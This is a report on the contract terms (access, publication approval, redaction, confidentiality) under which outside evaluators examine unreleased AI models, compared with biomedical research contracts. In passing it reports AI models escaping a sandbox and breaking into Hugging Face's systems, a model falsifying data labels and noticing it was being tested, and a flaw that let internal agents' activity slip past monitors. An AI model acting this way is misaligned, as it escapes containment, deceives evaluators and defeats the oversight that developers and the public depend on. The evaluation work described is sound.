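# Contract terms that govern outside researchers' access to unreleased AI models

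## The contracts and their biomedical counterparts

Companies that build advanced AI models sometimes let outsiders examine an unreleased model, meaning one that the public cannot use because it is awaiting release or reserved for the company's own staff. In this report, the company is the developer and the outside researcher or organisation is the evaluator. A private contract between them settles what the evaluator may see, what it may publish, who pays if something goes wrong and how the arrangement ends. Most of these contracts are unpublished. Biomedical researchers have signed comparable agreements for decades to obtain cell lines, patient records, and the money and drugs for clinical trials, and they have left a much fuller record of how particular clauses work in practice.

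### Why an evaluator needs a contract

Anyone can test a model without its developer's cooperation if its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are free to download. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done this several times. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its 2025 reports on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as "no company involvement" and its reports on GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 as "partnership". An unreleased model sits on the developer's own servers, so an evaluator needs credentials that only the developer can issue to query it. The contract records the developer's conditions for issuing them.

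A statute could instead give evaluators a right of access, as statutes do for inspectors in some older industries. American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector present, and the nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). AI has few such laws so far. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys the American laws and bills. California's SB 813, which passed in September 2026, creates an official designation for evaluators but does not require developers to use a designated evaluator. Illinois's SB 315 does require large developers to undergo a yearly third-party audit, starting in 2028. But the developer hires the auditor, so the law gives no particular evaluator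 a right of access. Kalkar and colleagues observe that, for now, outside evaluation typically happens when a company opts in or commissions and pays for the work, and in both cases the company controls the terms.

### What each side wants from it

Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, briefly sets out the developer's case in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Trade secrets are most exposed in an embedded assessment, where evaluators work inside the developer's offices or systems with nearly the same access as staff. Charnock and colleagues note that these evaluators may overhear conversations and absorb tacit knowledge, such as how engineers improve an agent. A rule about returning documents does not cover knowledge gained this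 way.

Developers also have reason to ask for strict handling rules, because attackers may try to reach their confidential material through an evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from that year. In March attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

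Developers also have an interest, which they advertise less, in limiting their legal and reputational exposure. An evaluator may discover that a monitoring system failed after the developer had publicly vouched for it, and the evaluator's records may end up in court. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach. They argue that developers will largely have to accept this risk, since an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing would reassure nobody. That seems right, but they also note that while participation is voluntary, a developer that grants access takes on risks that a developer that refuses will avoid. If a contract offers the developer no protection at all, the assessment may not take place.

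The evaluator wants enough access to reach a confident conclusion and enough freedom to publish both the conclusion and the grounds for it. It can get the access but lose much of the freedom to publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up rival developers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that this is a serious loss because the science of measuring whether AI systems might escape human control is so young that evaluators have no settled methods. Readers who see only the conclusion therefore have to take the evaluator's judgement on trust.

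The bargain between these interests comes down to a handful of working clauses.

| Clause | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Access | Which models, systems, documents and staff the evaluator may reach, and how it can ask for more |
| Security | Which devices, logs and storage rules the evaluator must accept |
| Publication | Whether the developer may read, delay or block a report |
| Redaction | What the developer may cut, and whether the evaluator may tell readers about the cuts |
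| Confidentiality | What the evaluator must keep secret, and for how long |
| Liability | Who pays for harm, and whether good-faith testing can lead to a lawsuit |
| Reuse | Who owns the test results and what each party may later do with them |
| Selection and payment | Who picks the evaluator and what the developer provides in return |
| Termination | Who may end the access, and which duties outlast it |

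### Three biomedical contracts

A material transfer agreement (MTA) is a contract under which one laboratory gives another a biological material such as a cell line or a mouse strain. MTAs have routinely accompanied such transfers in the life sciences since the 1980s, according to the National Research Council's *Sharing Publication-Related Data and Materials* (2003). The Council's *Finding the Path* (1999) records a conference at which Harry Klee, a scientist who moved from the agricultural company Monsanto to the University of Florida, described Monsanto's MTA, which was simple by industry standards. Recipients could not pass the material on without written approval and had to use it for research rather than profit. Monsanto accepted no liability for what they did with the material and wanted the first chance to negotiate a licence on anything they invented with it.

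Unreleased AI models resemble biomedical research materials in their scarcity. *Materials Transfer in Academia* (2021), a guide from the Council on Governmental Relations, an association of American research universities, observes that researchers usually have many possible sources of funding but often only one source for a critical material. An evaluator who needs a particular unreleased model is in the same position, so the provider can demand more in return for access. Klee said bluntly that a researcher with nothing to offer the company in return should not expect to get the material. Joan Leonard, then general counsel of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, told the same conference that universities have a duty to create and spread knowledge, while companies have a duty to extract value for their shareholders. She found it difficult to say how the two duties could be reconciled.

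A data use agreement (DUA) sets what a recipient may do with data that are not public, usually patient data. Researchers must sign one before they can download MIMIC, a database of intensive-care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They promise, among other things, not to try to identify any patient and not to share the data. Evaluators are in a similar position when they read a developer's incident logs, ag

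 transcripts and internal policies, because they also receive information that is easy to copy and would do harm if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers screen what evaluators take away, as trusted research environments do for health data. But a DUA mainly protects patients, who are not parties to it, while an AI confidentiality clause mainly protects the company that signs it, except where the information could help somebody do harm. There is therefore less reason to defer to the AI clause.

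A clinical trial agreement is a contract between a drug company and the academics who test its product. In 1987, for example, Flint Laboratories, the maker of the thyroid drug Synthroid, contracted with Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare Synthroid with competing preparations. The company stood to lose sales if the competitors proved equivalent. Clinical trial agreements are the closest match to the AI contracts because the company's own product is being tested and the company has a financial stake in the result. A hospital that shares records under a data use agreement (DUA) seldom has as much at stake in the findings, and a company that ships a reagent under a material transfer agreement (MTA) mostly worries about who will own the resulting invention. The history of drug trials therefore deserves the most weight on publication and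 the handling of unfavorable results. The MTA record is more relevant to ownership and reuse, and the DUA record to the handling of information.

None of the three quite covers an embedded assessment, in which the evaluator interviews staff and tests live systems; bank examination comes nearer.

### Where the comparison fails

A laboratory that has sent a mouse strain to a colleague cannot easily get it back. The mice breed, so material transfer agreements (MTAs) use terms such as "progeny", "unmodified derivatives" and "modifications" to determine who owns the descendants. An evaluator of an AI model usually has no copy of it. The evaluator sends queries to the model on the developer's computers, and the developer can revoke its credentials at once. The developer can use this as a sanction without filing a lawsuit or explaining itself publicly. If the parties later disagree about a result,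 the evaluator cannot rerun the test unless the contract keeps the access open.

The small number of developers makes that sanction more severe. A pharmacologist who falls out with one drug company can look for work with many others, but an evaluator of the most capable models deals with only a few companies and will need the same ones again when the next model is ready. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says the likely result is implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could cost the evaluator future access. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on incentives rather than documented cases of evaluators giving in to that pressure.

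Drug companies also need their testers in a way that AI developers mostly do not, because a company generally cannot sell a new drug without trial evidence. In the view of Kalkar and colleagues, independent evaluation of AI still depends on the goodwill of a small group of companies. If an evaluator holds out for better terms, the developer may go ahead without the evaluation.

In another respect, the comparison is unfair to developers. A trial report that finds a drug useless hurts the maker and helps nearly everyone else, whereas a report on an AI developer's safeguards can itself be dangerous. Charnock and colleagues report that METR's pilot embedded assessment at Anthropic in March 2026 found a flaw whose details would have been dangerous to publish before it was repaired. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that a program reads from its surroundings, made Anthropic's software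 misclassify the activity of its internal AI agents, so its monitors were much less likely to check that activity. The details would have shown readers how to evade the monitors. This problem is familiar to biologists who work on pathogens but rare in drug trials, so experience with those trials is a poor guide to how much power developers should have to cut dangerous details.

### "Protects" and "chills"

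A contract term can protect scrutiny, chill it, or do both. It protects scrutiny if it allows an examination that the developer would otherwise refuse, or if it ensures that the evaluator can keep working and reporting after the findings become unwelcome. It chills scrutiny if evaluators drop, soften or delay work because they fear it, even if nobody enforces it. Charnock and colleagues think that a ban on taking copies offsite may persuade a developer to give onsite evaluators access to more of its systems. They also warn that too much control over the evaluator's notes could undermine the independence of the assessment.

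In 2003, a National Research Council committee sorted terms for sharing research materials in a way that carries over fairly well to AI models. It accepted clauses that stop a recipient from passing a material on or using it in human subjects. It rejected clauses that give the provider ownership of the recipient's results, limit publication or force coauthorship, because these extend the provider's rights beyond the material to the recipient's own work. By the same reasoning, a clause about the model and the developer's secrets needs less justification than a clause about what the evaluator may conclude.

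The distinction is less clear when the material is itself secret. The committee was writing about materials that a scientist had already described in print, and it treated separately the case in which the provider also shares confidential information. Nearly everything about an unreleased model is confidential, and a contract can make the evaluator's findings confidential too. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from some of the company's agreements with evaluators. These define OpenAI's confidential information to include the outputs of its unreleased models and any work the evaluator creates by using those models, so the definition covers the evaluator's own test results.

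Chilling is also hard to observe, because work that an evaluator never began leaves no trace. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. This is decent evidence that the veto did not distort the finished text, but it cannot settle whether they would have written a sharper first draft without it. METR (2026) likewise reported no changes that it considered problematic when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. But it warned readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. A documented case in which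 a company invoked a clause, or a researcher gave up a study because of one, is stronger evidence than either party's assurance that all went well, and such assurances are stronger evidence than guesses from the wording alone.

### What is known about the unpublished texts

The contracts stay secret partly because of their own terms. In OpenAI's excerpts, the evaluator must keep the agreement's terms and conditions confidential. Evaluators also take their own precautions. METR (2026) restricts information about its work on unreleased models, including which developer it is working with, to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. Because the contract terms are undisclosed, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) judges evaluators' access and independence by observable signs.

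The excerpts from OpenAI are the nearest thing to a primary text. OpenAI describes them as illustrative and does not name the evaluators who signed them. They cover publication, confidentiality and the right to use results, but not liability or termination. The evaluator is called a "Supplier" in two of the excerpts, while the terms in the third are "Researcher" and "Receiving Party", which suggests that OpenAI has used more than one form of agreement. For other engagements, the public sources are company announcements and the short statements that evaluators attach to their reports. These are summaries by interested parties, and outsiders cannot check them against the contracts.

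Terms also change quickly, even between the same two parties. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review on 20 October 2026 under a full veto and expected later work to proceed on different terms. METR's assessment of 5 November appeared under an arrangement that let Anthropic redact any non-public information but let METR disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. A claim about what Anthropic's contract with METR allows therefore needs a date and usually the name of the engagement.

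## What the contracts let evaluators examine

The access clause of an AI contract has to specify more than a material transfer agreement, which can name a single mouse strain, because an AI developer has many versions of each model, records about them, and staff who know things the records leave out. The parties also have to agree on how long the evaluator will have access, where the work will happen, and who decides on requests for more access. For the first few years, evaluators mostly got little more than a model to query. Almost all the broader arrangements date from 2026.

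### Testing a nearly finished model

Since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints, versions of a model saved during training. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. Evaluators typically sent prompts to such models and received answers through an interface. They could not see the systems in which the company's own staff were using the model.

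In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most a week. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that in three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious faults, but usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. Apart from wanting to launch quickly, developers have a reason to keep the window short, since a model may change so much in 20 business days that the public never receives the version tested.

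In September 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, tested a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It had access for three days and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. According to Apollo's *A Science of Scheming*, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41 to 51% of samples, Astra remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the three-day window, the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. More time would not have stopped Astra from noticing the tests, but it might have let Apollo find out how much this affected the results.

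In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that no test of a final checkpoint, however long, could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, and how much depends partly on the company's monitors and procedures. An evaluator who can only send prompts to the model learns almost nothing about either.

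### Records, staff and live systems

Anthropic went further in 2025, when METR reviewed the company's pilot risk report. METR received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. OpenAI gave METR much less for one evaluation that year. According to Charnock and colleagues, it provided an attestation, or formal confirmation, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An attestation takes the developer little effort and exposes no secrets. It can reassure evaluators that they have not missed something the developer already knows, but they have to take the developer's word for it.

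Between February and March 2026, METR ran a larger exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined companies instead of particular releases, and METR designed it to be repeatable on its own schedule. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model reasons before it answers. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. Some of this information came from their answers to a detailed questionnaire METR wrote. One weakness of the exercise is that these answers are the companies' own accounts of themselves. Another is that the public report, as METR acknowledged, left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

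METR has also tested internal monitoring, first in a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 with a single evaluator, and later at OpenAI.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how its models had behaved. A later paper on embedded assessments by Charnock and colleagues describes their access most fully. The evaluators worked through roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. The parties had planned two days onsite, but OpenAI agreed to two further visits and the work took six days. The evaluators used the extra visits to clarify how OpenAI had assembled the datasets and to address gaps in earlier drafts of their report.

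Even so, they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had far more text than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 in computing credits. The access clause was therefore only one limit on what they could examine, since an evaluator with six days to read a million entries can in practice read only a sample.

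In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators more access. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside team with ongoing access, desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September, and on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

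The four agreements differ a good deal, and Apollo's has the broadest subject matter. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice it. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised selected unreleased models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions during training, and conversations with researchers.

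METR's first assessment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards it for success. METR can sample checkpoints and records from that run and sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarks that this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, because although Goodfire will publish some findings, its main audience is its client, which makes the work closer to consulting than to outside scrutiny.

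The table sets these engagements side by side. A dash means that the parties' announcements, as cited in this section, give no figure.

| Evaluator and developer | Staff | Duration | Access | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, February to March 2026 | – | Two months | Strongest internal models with raw reasoning; non-public information | Companies approved what became public; omissions not individually marked |
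| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | 1 | Three weeks | Part of the internal monitoring of AI agents | Narrow scope; one-off |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | – | Six days | Transcripts and message-board entries from one incident | No queries to the model involved; no direct view of infrastructure data |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | 6 | Ongoing | Employee-like access | Contract unpublished |
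| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | 6 | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Free conversation only with pre-approved staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | – | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI rules on requests for more; no published results on internal-only models |
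| METR at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | – | – | Checkpoints and records from the largest reinforcement learning run | One run only in the first phase |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | – | – | Internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The terms also cover where evaluators work. Working onsite reduces the risk that somebody steals an evaluator's credentials, and Transluce's staff will use devices that OpenAI provides. Similarly, banks inspected by the European Central Bank must give inspectors a lockable office and read-only access to the relevant systems. Security requirements usually conflict with evaluators' interests, but working onsite also helps evaluators because they don't have to rely on a copy of the system. Developers change their internal tools and permissions so often that a replica built for remote testing may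 no longer match the system that staff use.

### Levels and parity

In these announcements, "access" covers many different arrangements, and two proposals are meant to make them comparable. The January 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time, each of which a contract can grant or withhold.

Access to the model ranges from black-box to white-box. A black-box evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning. A grey-box evaluator also gets limited access to the model's internals and can train it further on custom data. This evaluator may see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and can use it to estimate how likely a behaviour is without waiting for it to appear in samples. A white-box evaluator can inspect and alter the model's internal states directly. Each step makes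 evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability but exposes more of the developer's proprietary information. Outsiders can use next-word probabilities, for example, to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Developers can reduce the risk by offering deep access through an interface that keeps the model's weights on their own servers.

Information has grades of its own. On internal test results, a developer might give bare assertions, or describe its methods and sample sizes, or hand over full reports and transcripts. The paper combines the model and information scales into three access levels:

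- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update or a model of low risk.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a release with a significant jump in capability.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change or a case where the decision to deploy depends on the result.

The EU code calls for "appropriate" access and describes it with phrases such as "best practice" and "state of the art", but doesn't specify what an evaluator should receive. Charnock and colleagues believe that their levels correspond to those phrases, though regulators have not necessarily adopted that reading. Judging from Apollo's summary, its three days with GPT-6 Astra look like AL1 on this scale, even though Astra was a new flagship rather than a minor update.

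The levels work best for tests of what a model can do. They fit embedded assessments less well because they make little provision for interviewing engineers or examining live systems. For embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues propose parity of access in a September 2026 paper from GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. Under their proposal, evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own staff who carry out similar risk assessments, or as its senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. This covers infrastructure, documents and people, including meetings and internal messaging channels. Evaluators can use each of these three kinds of evidence to check the others. For example, an incident log can show them which system to test, and an engineer can explain a weakness that nobody wrote down.

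Parity with the developer's internal risk team has a practical advantage over a list of permitted items, because a list may be obsolete within months. If the risk team gains a new tool, an evaluator with parity gains it too. Parity also limits the evaluator's access to what that team can see. However, the developer decides what the team sees. If management keeps the team away from a troubled training run, the evaluator will miss the run as well. A parity clause probably needs to name the role whose access the evaluator will match and require some independent check on what that role can access.

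The GovAI paper also recommends continuous assessments, arguing that findings become outdated as internal systems change and that a hard deadline discourages evaluators from pursuing unexpected results. Apollo's and Transluce's terms at OpenAI are both for fixed periods. Fixed periods let both sides plan staff time, which matters when few organisations can do this work, and the paper accepts them for pilots. But extending the Hugging Face investigation from two days to six required OpenAI's agreement. A contract could instead entitle the evaluator to a limited extension after an unexpected finding.

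### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, but many AI safety researchers said that the November programme fell far short of it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none had access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging service. She argued that interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have overlooked. Apollo's terms include a list of approved employees. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must bring the company in before any substantive conversation.

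OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the whitelist, and that they have a process for getting company statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the access was deep and covered some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

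Slack in particular raises legitimate concerns because its channels mix safety discussions with personal information and commercial plans. Charnock and colleagues include messaging channels in what parity should cover, though they warn that staff who know an evaluator is reading may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

Part of the disagreement arises because OpenAI used two different standards. Altman's pledge compared evaluators with employees. Ten days later OpenAI published a document by Ahmad that defined access by its purpose, saying it should let assessors challenge the company's assumptions, find risks it had missed and reach their own conclusions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The November announcement follows the second standard. It offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending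 on what each evaluation needs. A purpose-based standard is reasonable, and assessing one training run does not obviously require unrestricted access. But it lets the developer judge what the purpose requires, a discretion that an employee-based standard would have limited.

The best evidence that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge comes from Transluce, a party to one of the contracts. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. This admission carries weight because Transluce has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Mowshowitz also concludes that the pilot falls short, but welcomes it because OpenAI ran it voluntarily and the evaluators and their projects are good. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the programme satisfies OpenAI's separate commitments under an agreement called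 the White House Accord, but notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. That reading seems fair, since the pilot is a real advance on three days with a checkpoint but is not what Altman promised. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the terms, which will show whether OpenAI meant the pilot as a first step.

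### Requests for more, and a record of refusals

Even a carefully drafted clause will omit something that evaluators discover they need during the work. For example, METR and Redwood Research found that their first batch of transcripts from the Hugging Face incident had limitations and asked for a more comprehensive set. Under Transluce's terms with OpenAI, OpenAI decides whether to grant such requests. It has reason to want the final decision, because every new permission creates a security burden and the two sides may disagree in good faith about whether a document is relevant.

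Transluce's arrangement is unusual because Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. If Transluce read twenty of OpenAI's tests for deception and judged them sound, a reader would take that conclusion differently on learning that OpenAI had declined to show ten others. Without this record, a report could read the same whether the evaluator found no problem or could not look where the problem might be. The record also discourages developers from refusing reasonable requests, since they must expect the public to hear of it.

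Disagreements can go up from OpenAI's contact person to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The staff whose work is being assessed therefore don't necessarily have the final say.

In the GovAI paper, Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant requests for relevant information by default and give the evaluator a specific reason for any refusal. Transluce's published terms don't include this, but they do let the public learn that a developer has refused. A contract could easily contain both terms. The evaluator could then tell readers whether the developer's reason was a good one, which would also protect a developer that had refused for sound security reasons.

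A record of refusals covers only the requests an evaluator makes. It omits documents the evaluator didn't suspect existed and requests the evaluator dropped because a refusal seemed certain. Transluce also didn't disclose in its announcement what it sought and failed to get while negotiating the contract, when a developer can keep a system out of scope without formally refusing anything. An evaluator could provide much of this missing negotiation history by publishing its initial list of requests alongside the access it received.

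## Publication approval and delay

The publication clause determines how much of an evaluator's findings anyone else will see. It can allow a developer to read a report before it appears, comment on it, delay it or forbid it. People often call all four powers "review", which makes very different contracts sound alike. OpenAI, for example, said in 2025 that it reviews and approves outside assessments for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpts it published with that statement also give it the power to stop publication.

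### Reading, commenting, delaying and forbidding

If a developer has only the right to read a report first, the evaluator must send it a draft some days before publication but can publish even if the developer objects. METR's exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 came close to this. The companies decided which of their secrets could appear, but they had no right to approve the industry-wide report. METR considered this a real improvement because it previously had to submit certain evaluation reports for approval.

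According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), the companies saw a draft of METR's report about a week in advance, and any of them could also have left the pilot silently, in which case METR would have treated it as never having taken part. The assessment is a machine-made summary of the report, so it is weaker evidence than METR's own words. If the summary is right, a company could have kept itself out of the report but could not have blocked it.

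A right to comment obliges the evaluator to consider the developer's response before publishing. The contract should specify who decides if they disagree, since a developer that can insist on its comments is in effect editing the report. Comments often help, as when Jurkovic and colleagues adopted some of Anthropic's wording suggestions and improved part of their methodology after its feedback. But readers usually can't see what the comments changed.

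In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. Anthropic planned changes to its report during the review, so METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for the planned changes, with an appendix explaining how they differed. In the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. This is a good way to handle changes planned during a review, and any contract with a comment stage could require the evaluator to keep and publish both versions, with little extra work for either side.

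A right to delay publication takes the most drafting. The parties have to agree on what event starts the delay period, which might be the end of fieldwork, delivery of a draft or notice of a flaw. They also have to decide the maximum length of the delay, the grounds on which the developer may ask for one, and whether a revised draft starts a new period. Without a maximum, the developer can block publication indefinitely.

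A right to forbid publication can be an approval clause, which requires the evaluator to get written consent for each publication, or a ban on a whole subject, which the parties agree before anyone knows the findings. OpenAI's excerpts include an approval clause. The evaluator may publish research only for non-commercial purposes and with OpenAI's written approval, and must leave out confidential information unless OpenAI has agreed in advance to its disclosure. The excerpts list no grounds for refusal and set no deadline for OpenAI's answer, so OpenAI could block a paper by not replying, though the full contracts may contain a deadline.

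Another excerpt is less restrictive for academics. It exempts non-commercial research on publicly available versions of OpenAI's technology, and it ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. But the developer may replace a model within months, so two years is a long time to wait for results about it.

### Sponsors' rights in drug trials

The best evidence on how often companies obtain these powers comes from clinical trial protocols, the plans that researchers submit to an ethics committee before they recruit patients. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, Briel and colleagues, PLOS Medicine, 2016) examined protocols that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. The study identified 647 randomised trials with industry involvement, found 388 corresponding journal publications,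 and compared the publication rights described in the protocols with those described in the articles.

Of the 647 protocols, 456 mentioned an agreement on publication. In 393 of these, or 86%, the company had the right to disapprove manuscripts or at least to review them. Only 39 left the academics unconstrained, and the other 24 referred to separate documents that the researchers could not obtain. The 86% combines the right to review a manuscript with the right to suppress it, so it does not measure how many companies had a veto.

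An earlier Danish study separates the veto more clearly from other constraints on publication. In a JAMA research letter, *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials*, Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) examined 44 protocols that ethics committees in Copenhagen had approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty described some constraint on publication. In 22, or half of the protocols, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. The researchers found similar constraints in another 44 protocols from 2004. The samples are small and come from one city, but half is a more realistic guide than 86% to how often a sponsor could stop a paper.

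Most of the journal articles did not disclose these constraints. None of the publications from the 1994 and 1995 trials mentioned them. In the larger study, Kasenda and colleagues found an agreement in the protocols of 268 published trials, but 197 of the resulting articles did not mention it. In 25 articles, the authors implied that they had been free to publish, but 18 of the matching protocols contained restrictions. Evaluators of AI models have disclosed more so far. METR, for example, states at the top of its recent reviews whether the developer could veto or redact them.

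American universities' own reports were more encouraging. Mello, Clarridge and Studdert (2005), in *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry*, surveyed the officials who negotiate trial contracts at 122 medical schools and heard from 107. More than 85% said their office would not approve a clause that let the sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. They agreed much less about subtler forms of control. Half would let the sponsor draft the manuscript, and 40% would not. About a quarter would let the sponsor insert its own statistical analyses, just under half would refuse, and the rest were unsure.

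These answers describe American negotiators' policies, not the contracts they signed, and the officials had some reason to present their standards favourably. In the same survey, 69% said competition for research money created pressure to compromise on contract language. Still, an established university has other sponsors and a contracts office with standing rules, which it can use to refuse a sponsor's veto over publication. A small nonprofit that needs access to one particular unreleased model has much less bargaining power.

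In *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science*, Blumenthal and colleagues (1997) surveyed more than 2,000 American life scientists. About a fifth had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. The most common reason was to allow time for a patent application, but 28% of those who had delayed said they did so to slow the spread of undesired results. Some of these scientists were protecting their own interests rather than a sponsor's, but a contract that allows delay for any reason permits delay to hold back undesired results as well as to protect inventions.

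### Betty Dong's thyroid study

Betty Dong's 1987 contract with Flint Laboratories shows how a sponsor can use an approval clause when a finding threatens its product. The contract made her data confidential and prohibited her from publishing them without Flint's written consent. *Thyroid Storm*, a 1997 editorial by JAMA deputy editor Drummond Rennie, describes the dispute that followed.

Dong finished the study in 1990 and found Synthroid and three competing preparations equivalent. By then Flint belonged to Boots Pharmaceuticals, which spent the next few years attacking the work and complaining to the university. University inquiries found only minor problems that Dong could easily correct. She submitted the paper to JAMA in April 1994. Five reviewers approved it, and the journal scheduled it for publication on 25 January 1995.

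Boots then invoked the clause. The university's lawyers warned Dong and her co-authors that the university would not help them defend any lawsuit, and she withdrew the paper less than two weeks before it was due to appear. Later that year, Boots employees published their own analysis of her data in another journal and reached the opposite conclusion. The Wall Street Journal reported the affair in April 1996, and the Food and Drug Administration also pressed the company. Knoll, which had by then bought Boots's drug business, dropped its objections, and JAMA published the paper in April 1997, about seven years after Dong had finished the work. She and her co-authors estimated that Americans could save $356 million a year by switching to the equivalent products.

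Boots said that the study was flawed, and never that it wanted to protect sales. AI developers now also justify their reviews on grounds of accuracy. Boots's criticisms may have been sincere, and a sponsor often does know its product better than an outsider. But a right to comment would have been enough, since Boots could have published its objections next to the paper for doctors to judge. The approval clause instead gave Boots the final say on whether its own objections were valid. Medical journal editors later adopted a rule against such clauses.

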